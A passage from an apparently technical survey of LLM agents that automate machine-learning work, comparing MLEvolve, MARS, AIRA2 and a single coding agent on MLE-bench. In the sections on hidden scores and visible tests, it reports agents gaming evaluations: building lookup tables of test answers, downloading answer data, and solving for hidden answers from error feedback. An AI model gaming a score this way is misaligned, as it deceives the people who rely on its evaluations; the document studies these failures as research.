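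## MLEvolve and MARS: trees whose branches share what they learn

A branch of a search tree is one draft and all the candidates that descend from it. In a plain tree, the branches share very little. AIDE's summary includes the idea and score of each earlier attempt but not its code, and the operators of Toledo and colleagues show the model only the other attempts made from the same parent. If one branch produces a better loss function and another a better way to clean the data, neither prompt contains both. Crossover can combine them, but the evolutionary agent in AIRA-dojo applies it at a fixed rate, whether or not the search is stuck.

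*ML-Master* (2025) draws its memory from a candidate's parent nodes and siblings. The parents keep a line of work coherent and the siblings add variety, but discoveries in distant branches still do not reach the prompt. MLEvolve and MARS, both from 2026, share findings across the whole tree. MLEvolve puts strong candidates from other branches into the prompt, while MARS passes on short written lessons.

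### How MLEvolve links its branches

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and East China Normal University released MLEvolve's code in February 2026 and a paper, *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), in June. The system grew out of one that the same group had described in *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Both systems run MCTS over complete scripts and add a second kind of link between them. The group calls this Monte Carlo graph search, and the 2026 version, which changes its behaviour as time passes, Progressive Monte Carlo graph search. The search graph is

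$$G = (V, E), \qquad E = E_T \cup E_{ref}$$

where $V$ is the set of candidates. A primary edge, in $E_T$, joins a candidate to the parent whose code it modifies, as in any tree. A reference edge, in $E_{ref}$, joins it to another candidate that the model also saw in the prompt. Without reference edges, the method is ordinary MCTS. MLEvolve has four ways to make a new candidate:

1. Primary expansion. The model sees only the parent and drafts, debugs or improves as in AIDE.
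2. Intra-branch evolution. The model also sees the nearest earlier candidates in the same branch, including failures, and works out which changes helped.
3. Cross-branch reference. The model also sees the best candidates from all branches and can borrow from them.
4. Multi-branch aggregation. The model sees the best work of several branches and writes a new draft, which starts a new branch.

MLEvolve begins with three drafts and uses primary expansion while it makes progress. When three attempts in a row fail to improve a branch's best score, it draws on that branch's own history. Later in the run, it also draws on strong candidates from other branches, once there are any. After six steps without a new overall best, it aggregates, which can add at most two branches. Brilliantov and colleagues note that each candidate still has exactly one parent. Other candidates enter only as reference text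 in the prompt.

In the invented house-price run, AIDE never went back to the linear regression. Suppose MCTS has given that branch a few more rounds and its error has reached 0.125, while the boosted trees are stuck at 0.126. Reviewing the boosted-tree branch's history does not help, so the next prompt contains the best boosted-tree script and, as a reference, the linear regression. The model writes a script that averages their predictions and gets an error of 0.118. This script is a child of the boosted-tree script, so only the boosted-tree branch gets credit for the gain.

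The 2026 paper illustrates the operators with two cases from a competition on identifying 19 bird species in sound recordings. Most species are absent from most recordings, so easy "absent" answers can dominate training. In the first case, a branch had stalled with a loss function that treats present and absent species alike. MLEvolve replaced it with a loss from another branch that gives easy "absent" answers much less weight, and kept the network, random seed and data split. In the second case, aggregation combined a network from two branches with a sound filter from a third. The combined script used the same kind of loss that MLEvolve had replaced in the first case. The paper gives no scores for these scripts, so the cases don't show whether the changes helped.

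### From exploring to refining

MLEvolve walks down the primary edges by a variant of the UCT rule. At node $x$ it takes the branch

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left\{ Q(x,a) + c(t)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N(x))}{\varepsilon+N(x,a)}} \right\}$$

The symbols are the same as in standard UCT, except for $\varepsilon$, a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $c(t)$, which replaces the fixed constant $C$ and falls from $\sqrt{2}$ to 0.5 during the run.

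Suppose a node has ten visits. Child A has six visits and an average reward of 1.33, and child B has three visits and an average of 1.0. At the start of the run, the totals are 2.23 for A and 2.26 for B, so the search selects B. Near the end, they are 1.65 and 1.45, so it selects A.

The reward is −1 for a script that fails, 1 for one that works without improving its branch's best score, and 2 for one that sets a new best for its branch. The size of the improvement doesn't affect the reward, so a gain of 0.0001 from noise earns as much as a real advance. A weak branch that keeps improving on its own poor scores can also earn more than a strong branch that has stopped improving.

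MLEvolve corrects for this by ranking candidates on their actual scores later in the run. With probability $1-w(t)$, it ignores the tree and picks one of the three best candidates found so far, with chances proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3 (about 55%, 27% and 18%). In a 12-hour run, $w$ stays at 1 for the first six hours, then falls to 0.2 by about 8.4 hours and stays there, so that four picks in five come from the top three.

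Du and colleagues measured the change by how evenly the search spread its attempts over the branches. MLEvolve's effective number of active branches fell from 4.8 to 2.8, while plain MCTS stayed near 4.3. The paper also proves one proposition about how many pairs of branches a single prompt can bring together and another about how often the ranking rule returns to the best candidates. Neither implies that a combined script will score better.

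### What MLEvolve remembers, and how it edits code

A record of each attempt's plan, outcome and analysis goes into a memory that covers the whole run. To search it, MLEvolve ranks the records by shared keywords and separately by similarity of meaning, then merges the two lists:

$$score(d) = \frac{\alpha}{k + r_{lex}(d)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{k + r_{vec}(d)}$$

where $r_{lex}$ and $r_{vec}$ are the positions of record $d$ in the two lists, $\alpha$ sets their relative weight, and $k$ is a smoothing constant. Storing and retrieving records takes no extra LLM calls for reflection.

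MLEvolve searches the memory at two points. When planning, it queries the memory with a rough plan, then revises the plan based on similar successes and failures. When debugging, it queries the memory with the error message and retrieves fixes for similar errors. AIDE lacked such a record when it imported the missing XGBoost library again. MLEvolve also has a fixed list of suitable models for each kind of task. This is a form of retrieval across tasks, but it helps only with the first drafts.

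A planner first decides which modules of the script to change and why, and a coder then makes the change. The coder writes a whole script when there is nothing reliable to build on, works module by module on complex tasks, and otherwise replaces only the affected lines. In one competition on eye disease, a branch had stopped improving after several attempts at regularisation. The planner attributed this to the network itself and specified a second image network alongside the first. It also listed what the coder had to leave unchanged, including the frozen layers and the format of the inputs and outputs.

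### MARS: making slow candidates pay for their time

MARS, short for Modular Agent with Reflective Search, also selects candidates with UCT, but running time affects the reward. Chen and colleagues rescale validation scores as AIRA-dojo does, so $G(v)$ runs from 0 for the worst candidate so far to 1 for the best. The reward is then

$$R(v) = G(v)\cdot\left[\frac{t(v)}{L(v)}\right]^{w}, \qquad w = -0.07$$

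where $t(v)$ is the candidate's running time and $L(v)$ is its time limit. Because $w$ is negative, a shorter running time gives a higher reward. Halving the time raises the reward by about 5%. With a limit of four hours, a one-hour script gets 1.10 times its rescaled score, while a script that uses all four hours gets exactly its rescaled score.

The penalty's effect depends on the worst candidate in the run so far. Suppose two scripts reach accuracies of 0.90 and 0.92, and the better one takes twice as long. If the worst candidate scored 0.50, the rescaled scores are 0.95 and 1, and the two rewards are almost equal. If the worst scored 0.88, the rescaled scores are 0.5 and 1, and the slower script earns a much higher reward. One very bad early draft can therefore make the search much more sensitive to speed.

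Chen and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty of −0.15, which led the search to favour trivial, fast scripts. This happened because a one-minute script would need a rescaled score of only 0.44 to match the best possible four-hour script under a four-hour limit, compared with 0.68 at −0.07.

The formula does not account for the time left in the run. A four-hour script gets the same reward in the first hour as in the eighteenth, although late in a 24-hour run it may be the last one the agent has time to execute.

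### Modules and lessons

Before the search, MARS extracts the metric, analyses the data, and makes one fixed split of the data into training and validation sets, usually 80:20. It also searches the web for candidate models. The first drafts use a light model, and later drafts are more ambitious. If the best score stalls, MARS returns to the root and writes a new draft.

Each solution is a repository instead of a single script. One agent describes the idea, another divides it into modules such as data loading, model and training, and a third writes and tests each module before joining them with a main script. On MLE-bench Lite, the best solutions averaged 1,104 lines in 6.7 files, compared with 475 lines in one file when Chen and colleagues turned off the modular design. Later edits replace only the affected blocks of code.

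After a candidate runs, one agent extracts facts from its log. Another compares the candidate's code and results with the best earlier solution and writes a lesson that names the change, its effect and a general rule. For example, in a competition on detecting cancer in tissue images, an average of several models scored 0.976, while the best of those models scored 0.982 alone. The lesson was to avoid simple averages of models that differ greatly in quality. Failed runs produce separate lessons about debugging. A reviewing agent removes duplicate lessons, and the prompts include the 30 most recent lessons, whichever branch they came from.

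The prompts require the model to cite each lesson it uses, so Chen and colleagues could count the citations. About 66% of solutions used at least one lesson, and 63% of the lessons used came from another branch. This shows that information moves between branches, but the citations don't measure whether the lessons improved the score. The 63% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the available lessons came from other branches.

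They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check all 3,611 lessons about solutions. It judged that 88% correctly linked the change in score to a change in the code, and a human check of 20 lessons gave 90%. But reading the code and logs cannot establish the cause the way a repeated run could. One published lesson, that combining features early is better for mixed tabular data, rests on a 0.28% difference between two solutions. If such a difference is noise, a shared memory spreads the mistake to every branch.

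### Scores

The table shows medal rates on all 75 competitions of MLE-bench, with one standard error over three runs.

| System | Backbone model | Hours | GPU | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | DeepSeek R1 | 12 | One A100 (80 GB) | 29.3% ± 0.8 |
| AutoMLGen | DeepSeek R1 | 12 | One A800 | 36.4% ± 1.2 |
| MLEvolve, February entry | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | One H200 | 61.3% ± 1.3 |
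| MLEvolve, June paper | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | One H200 | 65.3% ± 0.8 |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | One A100 (40 GB) | 24.4% ± 1.2 |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | One A100 (40 GB) | 37.8% ± 2.5 |
| MARS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | One A100 (40 GB) | 43.1% ± 1.6 |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | One A100 (40 GB) | 56.0% ± 1.5 |
| MARS+, with two trees in parallel | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | Two H100s | 62.7% ± 0.8 |

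MLEvolve beat MARS in half the time with the same backbone model, but it ran on a much faster GPU, so the scores do not show which design is better. MLEvolve gained four points with a newer model. According to the figures in *ScienceFlow*, the whole gain was on the medium and high groups, while the rate on Lite stayed at 80.3%. A later section covers Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison of MLEvolve with a single coding agent.

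MARS has the better-controlled comparison, because Chen and colleagues ran AIRA-dojo themselves on the same hardware. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, MARS led by 18 points, about six standard errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a random sample of 30 competitions, MARS won medals in 55.6% of runs, against 20.0% for AIRA-dojo. These gains are far larger than the spread between runs, but they come from the whole system, including the web search for models, the data analysis and the fixed validation split.

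MARS's long prompts are expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 24-hour run cost $60.50 per competition, compared with $39.00 for AIRA-dojo. A four-hour version cost $9.60 and still reached 28.4% (± 1.2), a little over two standard errors above AIRA-dojo's 24-hour result.

### Do the gains from sharing exceed the noise?

MLEvolve tests its mechanisms separately by removing or adding one at a time. All the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of medals, which is consistent with a single run per version, and the AutoMLGen paper confirms that its test used only one run.

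| Test | Version | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMLGen, 22 Lite competitions | Plain MCTS | 9 |
| | Adds the knowledge base | 11 |
| | Adds the branch's own history | 13 |
| | Adds references to other branches and aggregation | 15 |
| MLEvolve, 22 Lite competitions | Full system | 18 |
| | Without the graph search and its schedule | 15 |
| | Without the run's memory and the knowledge base | 15 |
| | Without separate planning and partial edits | 16 |
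| MLEvolve, nine competitions | Full system | 6 |
| | Without the branch's own history | 3 |
| | Without references to other branches | 5 |
| | Without the late focus on the top three | 5 |
| | Without the knowledge base | 4 |
| | Without the run's memory | 4 |

Sharing between branches adds two medals across 22 competitions in AutoMLGen and one across nine in MLEvolve, and neither gain exceeds the spread between runs. Du and colleagues report that AutoMLGen averaged 62.1% ± 3.0 over three Lite runs, which fits runs with 13, 13 and 15 medals. Two of the three full runs therefore won no more medals than the single run without sharing. The MLEvolve test is weaker still because one of its nine competitions is the kidney-image task. In OpenAI's version, that task's test folder contained the answers, so a medal there could reflect whether the agent found them.

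The loss of three medals on the Lite set is harder to dismiss. The full MLEvolve system's three main runs appear to have won 17, 18 and 18 medals. If the reduced versions vary as little, a drop to 15 is more than noise, but if they vary as much as AIDE did in Chen and colleagues' Lite runs (a standard deviation of about 2.3 medals), it could be chance. Either way, the version without graph search lost both the links between branches and the gradual shift to refining, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. The branch's own history had the largest effect in the nine-competition test, and using it requires no links between branches.

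Chen and colleagues plot medal rates for reduced versions of MARS as curves. They report a drastic drop without any memory and a smaller, consistent loss when MARS draws lessons from a solution's own logs without comparing it with the best solution. Both losses were larger on samples of ten medium-complexity and ten high-complexity competitions. These results support a shared memory, but they do not distinguish the effect of lessons from other branches from that of lessons within a branch. A test that limited each branch to its own lessons would distinguish them.

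With the time penalty, 19.5% (± 1.5) of candidates improved on the best validation score so far, compared with 16.1% (± 1.3) without it. These are the only numbers in the text that isolate the effect of budget awareness, and the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. Chen and colleagues also say that the penalised search won medals at a consistently higher rate than plain MCTS or greedy search.

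The evidence is firmer for a different way of managing time. ScienceFlow has a controller that decides which training jobs may start and stops those unlikely to produce anything useful in the time left. ScienceFlow won medals in 80.3% of Lite runs with the controller and 69.7% without it, over three seeds each, a gap of about three standard errors. Without the controller, the median time to a first medal in the eye-disease competition rose from 5.2 to 8.1 hours.

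## AIRA2: a hidden, fixed score to steer the search

Most of the systems described so far steer their search by scores that each script calculates itself. If those scores are unreliable, a longer search may only turn up more candidates with misleading scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes an agent that Meta released in March 2026 to address this problem. Its harness holds the validation answers, scores every candidate the same way and shows the agent only the result.

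### How a score can mislead a search

When each script draws its own validation rows, some scripts get easier rows than others. A weaker script with easy rows can then outrank a better one with hard rows, and the search builds on the weaker one.

Bugs in the evaluation code can do more damage than luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition on predicting whether a person will prefer one of two chatbot answers or call them a tie. One agent's script stored the true outcomes as column names, but its call to the scoring function listed the possible outcomes as 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. A greedy policy would keep working on this script for the rest of the run, because no later script could beat zero. Scripts can also compute the score on the wrong data, as some of AIDE's did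 by using training rows.

Even a correct score misleads when the search keeps the highest of many. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the case in which candidates differ both in true quality and in luck. Suppose true quality varies with standard deviation $s$, and each score has its own independent error with standard deviation $e$. The candidate with the best score out of $K$ then leads the average candidate by

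$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead}$$

Both are averages over many searches, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. In the table, true accuracy varies by one percentage point.

| Candidates | Error of each score | Measured lead of the winner | True lead of the winner |
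|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 points | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 16 | 2 points | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 1 point | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 16 | 1 point | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |

When validation scores have an error of two points, running 16 pipelines instead of four raises the true lead from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Halving the error while still running four pipelines raises the lead almost as much. For a model that is 90% accurate, reducing the error from two points to one takes about 900 validation rows instead of 225.

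The formula covers only the errors that candidates do not share, and candidates scored on the same rows have many errors in common. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in their own AutoML tool, which had been choosing its models on the test set. Selecting models this way inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a formula for independent errors predicts, because the tool scored all its candidates on the same rows. This is a good reason to use one fixed split.

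A fixed split still needs enough rows. In Hu and Tang's experiments, an LLM repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a selection set. With 16 questions in that set, the final version's score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also suspect that a version that scores well by luck can block later improvements, because new versions must beat its inflated score, but they could not isolate this effect.

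### What the gap costs in medals

Toledo and colleagues estimated how much unreliable scores hurt the agents in AIRA-dojo. Each agent searched as usual, guided by validation scores, and the researchers then picked the final candidate by its test score. This oracle selection raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, more than the new operators and MCTS did together.

They also let the test score guide the whole search, to see whether the damage came from the final choice or from earlier ones. This gained 9.4 points for the MCTS agent and 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, all of which came from choosing the final candidate by test score. The greedy agents gained more, 15 points with the new operators and 16.6 with AIDE's, but only a little over 60% of that came from the final choice. Earlier choices probably do more damage in a greedy search because it puts all its effort into whichever script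 has the best score.

These figures somewhat overstate what a better selection rule could achieve. Choosing the candidate with the highest test score partly selects for luck on the test rows, and a rule that doesn't use test scores can't reproduce that luck.

The good candidates usually ranked near the top by validation score. When Toledo and colleagues counted the best of the top three, the medal rate rose by about 10 points. That would help a user who can submit three solutions and find out which did best, but not one who has to commit to a single pipeline.

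### Splits, workers and parents

AIRA2's harness splits the labelled data at random once, before any search begins, and uses the same split for every candidate in every run.

| Part of the data | Share | Who has the answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Agent and harness | Training models |
| Search set | 10% | Harness only | Scoring each candidate during the search |
| Selection set | 10% | Harness only | Choosing the final solution after the search |

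When the agent submits a candidate, the harness runs it in a separate container, compares its predictions with the hidden answers and returns the score on the search set. The agent never calculates the official score, so a bug in its scoring code, like the one that produced 0.0, cannot affect the score that guides the search. The drawbacks are that someone has to prepare the extra splits for each competition, and that the submitted model learns from only 80% of the labelled data, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not retrain it on the rest.

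Eight workers search in parallel, each with its own H200 GPU, and the harness gives each worker a new job as soon as it finishes the last one. Each worker is a ReAct agent, an LLM that alternates between reasoning and running commands. It can inspect the data, try a small experiment and fix its own errors before it submits a candidate, whereas AIRA-dojo's operators wrote each script in one reply.

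In 85% of jobs the worker changes one earlier candidate, and in the other 15% it combines two. The harness picks these parents by rank. With $N$ candidates, the one at rank $r$ (1 is the best) has the probability

$$P(r) = \frac{(N+1-r)^{1/T}}{1^{1/T} + 2^{1/T} + \dots + N^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. Among ten candidates, the best has a 45% chance of selection, the next two have 27% and 15%, and the bottom five together have 2%. The rule becomes less greedy as the population grows. Among 100 candidates, the best has only about a 6% chance. Because selection depends only on rank, one extremely bad score does not shrink the differences between the other candidates, as it can in systems that rescale scores between the worst and the best.

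### Results with and without the hidden score

The team ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on each of the 30 competitions in OpenAI's subset and planned three runs per competition. It then removed one part of the system at a time. All rows but the last use Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the system has eight GPUs unless noted.

| Version | Percentile rank, 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Medal rate, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
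| Full AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% |
| Without the hidden score | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% |
| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 45.9% |
| Operators that write each script in one reply | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 52.2% |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 41.1% |
| Full AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 72.2% |

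Removing the hidden score hurt performance more than removing evolution or the ReAct agents did. At 24 hours, removing it lowered the percentile rank as much as removing seven of the eight GPUs. Without the score, the system also gained nothing between 24 and 72 hours, while the full system kept improving.

The paper's text reports this effect as a gain of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but its table implies 15.0 and 19.7. Uneven numbers of runs may explain the difference. The plan was 90 runs per version, but the medal rates are consistent with 101 for the version without the hidden score and 85 for the version without evolution. An average over runs would then give some competitions more weight than others. The effect is large by either pair of figures.

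The ablation replaces the whole scoring protocol, so it cannot show which part matters most. Agents in the reduced version drew their own splits, could see all the validation answers, and reported their own scores.

### Eight workers that share nothing

In the version without evolution, eight agents each wrote solutions from scratch. After each submission, the agent started again with no memory of its earlier work, and at the end the harness chose the solution that scored best on the selection set. This version was 7.8 points behind the full system at 24 hours and 10.8 points behind at 72 hours. It stopped improving after about nine hours, at roughly the score AIRA2 with one GPU reached after three days.

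Building on earlier candidates therefore worked better than ignoring them all. The experiment did not compare rank-based selection with a greedy policy, MCTS or a coding agent that keeps its own notes, so it does not show that evolution is the best way to use earlier work.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one run in which an unpromising candidate turned out to be useful. In a competition on the coupling between atoms in a molecule, a worker added a second prediction target to the network and the score got worse. The next worker started from that script and saw in the log that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger network for longer, and the result won a bronze medal. Later candidates reached gold. A greedy policy would have dropped the script after its first bad score. However, OpenAI's version of this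 competition lacks the test molecules' structures, so how these medals compare with other agents' depends on how each team prepared the data.

### Noise or overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues attributed the late decline in their 90-hour runs to overfitting. The AIRA2 team, which includes several of the same researchers, argues that noisy evaluation was to blame. They reproduced the decline by letting agents report their own scores, and it disappeared with the hidden score. They then checked whether the agent had fitted the search set. If it had, test results for solutions chosen by search score should have worsened as the run went on. Those results kept improving instead, and choosing by the untouched selection set made little difference. The gap to oracle selection was about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

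The last comparison is good evidence against memorisation of the search set within 72 hours. It also suggests that the selection set, which takes a tenth of the labels, adds little. But "noise" is a loose name for what the hidden score removed, because the experiment does not separate lucky splits from systematic errors, such as a scoring bug that always returns 0.0.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) independently supports the main claim. Claude-based agents developed models on eight datasets, from census tables to ImageNet, for up to several hundred iterations. They saw each model's score but not the validation data, and validation and held-out results stayed close throughout. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best. In another test, agents received the validation data and a prompt to maximise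 validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Hiding the validation data therefore seems to matter a lot. But the validation sets in the main experiments had at least 5,000 examples, far more than a tenth of a small Kaggle table.

With very little validation data, a search can overfit badly. In a test in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of the speed of computer-use agents, a coding agent used results from six models to develop methods for estimating a model's overall score from a sample of tasks. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

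Scores can also leak the answers in a hidden set. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long-running agent tasks, describes an agent that received the error on each hidden case, treated the errors as equations and solved for the answers over more than 400 submissions. AIRA2 returns a single score per candidate, which reveals far less.

Other evidence favours changing the validation set during a run. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studied coding agents that write game-playing programs and test them on game instances they choose. On one of the games, most sessions ended without the agent testing its final program on any new instance. When the researchers supplied new test instances midway, success on a hidden exam rose by 12.4 points, with gains in all nine pairs of sessions that finished, out of 12 started. These agents could study every instance they tested on, so the result may not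 carry over to hidden labels. Hu and Tang drew new questions every round in one setting, with three runs, and saw no final gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may appear when agents have more compute.

### Eight GPUs against one

AIRA2 had a hardware advantage over the rival systems, most of which had one GPU, while MARS+ and ML-Master 2.0 had two. The table gives results for selected systems after 24 hours, or 12 hours for MLEvolve.

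| System | Backbone model | GPUs | Percentile rank | Medal rate | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 41.1% |
| CobraAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 1 | 72.7 | 78.9% | 16.7% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 71.8 | 57.8% | 32.2% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2 | 69.9 | 64.4% | 24.4% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 69.6 | 61.1% | 36.7% |
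| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 64.1 | 57.8% | 22.2% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56.8 | 41.1% | 20.0% |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 39.5 | 25.8% | 8.8% |

With one GPU, AIRA2 did much better than AIRA-dojo but worse than MLEvolve and Famou-Agent 2.0, which used the same backbone model. AIRA2 also trained without a fifth of its training data, which the rivals kept. The team says it designed AIRA2 for large amounts of compute.

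CobraAgent, from the company Dalpha, won medals in 71 of 90 attempts (78.9%), compared with 65 (72.2%) for the best version of AIRA2. AIRA2 had the better percentile rank and won far more gold medals. The paper treats percentile rank as the main metric, but a user who only needs a bronze-level result would prefer CobraAgent, which also needs less hardware.

Some of AIRA2's results may reflect leaked answers, since hiding the search labels does not protect the test folder. The 30 competitions include the three whose files contained test answers in OpenAI's version. With Gemini 3.1, all of AIRA2's runs on the gesture competition reached the 100th percentile within three hours. On the smartphone competition at 24 hours, two runs beat about 5% of the human entrants and the third beat all of them. Finding the answers would explain the third run's score, but so could an unusually good solution.

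The team also fitted a formula for how the percentile rank $P$ grows with the number of workers $N$ and the hours $t$:

$$P(N,t) = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

The fitted values for Gemini 3 Pro Preview are $\alpha = 0.973$, $\gamma = 2.631$ and $\beta = 4.854$, and they match the measurements only with base-10 logarithms. The fit is close overall ($R^2 = 0.98$), but it overestimates the gain from going from four workers to eight. It predicts about four points at both 24 and 72 hours, while the measured differences were +0.6 and −0.5. The formula also assumes that the score in every competition approaches 100 with enough compute, but after 72 hours with Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 still beat only 9% of entrants in a competition on toxic comments and 12% in one on lung disease.

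For a budget of $C$ GPU-hours, the formula gives the best number of workers as $\sqrt{\gamma C/\beta}$, which is about four workers for six hours each when $C = 24$. In the measurements, several workers also scored higher than one, with 59.9 for eight workers running three hours and 56.8 for one worker running 24 hours, but the gap is smaller than the standard error of either result.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

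A stable score can still reward the wrong behaviour. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code and found that only six of the 11 were clean. On a task about financial questions, the harness had hidden its copy of the answers, but in one run the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet, built a lookup table of the correct answers and scored a perfect 1.0.

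Weco, the company behind AIDE, has studied the same problem in ordinary software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command of a database, but not the tests that combined those features. The team calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap, after the term for raising a score without doing what it should measure.

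Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, whether its outer loop was AIDE's tree search, a single chain of revisions, or Autoresearch's hill-climbing. With Claude Code as the inner agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three loops. No loop was consistently best, since AIDE had the highest hidden score with OpenAI's Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode. Longer searches did not close the gap and widened it in several settings.

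In one AIDE run, selecting by score on the visible tests led to the wrong choice. The task was to build a C compiler. An early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE instead selected a later candidate that used a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible tests' expected outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

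Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together, so part of the gap reflects lack of skill rather than gaming. Hiding the visible tests, as AIRA2 hides its labels, would have prevented the lookup table but not this more common failure. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

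### Several scores instead of one

A single score also cannot show why a change helped or hurt. In an image-compression model, for example, a change that makes files smaller may blur fine detail, and one overall score mixes the two effects. *ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) identifies such a pair of competing behaviours for a given model and adds a measurement, called a probe, for each.

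The search starts with the overall score alone. When the researchers supplied the extra measurements from the beginning, the agent concentrated on one kind of change and explored less. ConflictGuide therefore introduces them at a fixed later point, typically after 100 iterations. From then on, it keeps a change $e$ if

$$G > \tau_S \quad\text{or}\quad \big(G \in \mathcal{B} \ \text{and}\ A(e) > \tau_c\big)$$

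Here $G$ is the gain in the overall score, $\tau_S$ is the threshold for a substantial gain, $\mathcal{B}$ is a range of small gains between zero and $\tau_S$, and $A(e)$ measures how far the change eases the conflict. A change with a small gain, which could easily be noise, is kept only if the probes also show a clear improvement. A change that lowers the overall score is always rejected.

Xu and colleagues compared searches that continued from the same starting point with and without the probes. With the probes, the share of proposed changes that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. They report up to 28% lower error than Autoresearch across five kinds of model. The 28% comes from one search on a forecasting task. For a model that simulates fluid flow, the improvement was 10% in one of three searches and under 1% in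 the other two.

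## Malena: one coding agent without a search tree

In nearly all the systems described so far, an outer search program picks the candidate to work on and decides which earlier results the backbone model can read. In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues, of EPFL and Apple, tested how much of this program a strong coding agent still needs. They kept the backbone model, hardware and time fixed and added parts of a harness one at a time. They also built Malena, a single coding agent that works for 24 hours and decides for itself what to try next.

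Every run had one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. The main backbone model was GLM 5.2, which has downloadable weights. Most tests of individual harness parts used 29 competitions from the 30-task subset of OpenAI's original MLE-bench, including the broken ones. The comparison with other teams' harnesses used 30 competitions, with the four broken ones repaired.

### From chat replies to a shell

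The simplest condition, called Chat, resembles a single draft in AIDE. The model receives the task description and an automatic summary of the files, then replies with a complete script. If the script crashes or produces an invalid file, the harness sends back the error output and the model writes a corrected script. This continues until a script works or six hours have passed.

In the Oneshot condition, the model works as a coding agent in a folder with the data. It can open files and run commands, so it can check a column for missing values or test its code on a small sample before choosing a design. The prompt allows one full training run within the same six hours. The agent must leave a script, a file of predictions, a validation score and a written explanation of the design.

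Moving from Chat to Oneshot produced the largest gain in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another model with downloadable weights, improved most, and even the small Gemma 4 31B benefited. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, while the final versions clearly improved. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the final versions had more training as coding agents, because the underlying models were comparable.

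Leaked answers may have inflated the gain. The 29 competitions include the three with test answers in their files, which only the coding agent could open. The team did not repeat this comparison on the repaired tasks.

A harness can also do part of what a shell does. In AIRA2, replacing interactive agents with operators that write each script in one reply lowered performance by 5.5 percentile points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to their evolutionary loop, which passes output and error messages from one attempt to the next, so repeated single replies eventually do much the same work as an interactive agent.

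### Four ways of chaining sessions

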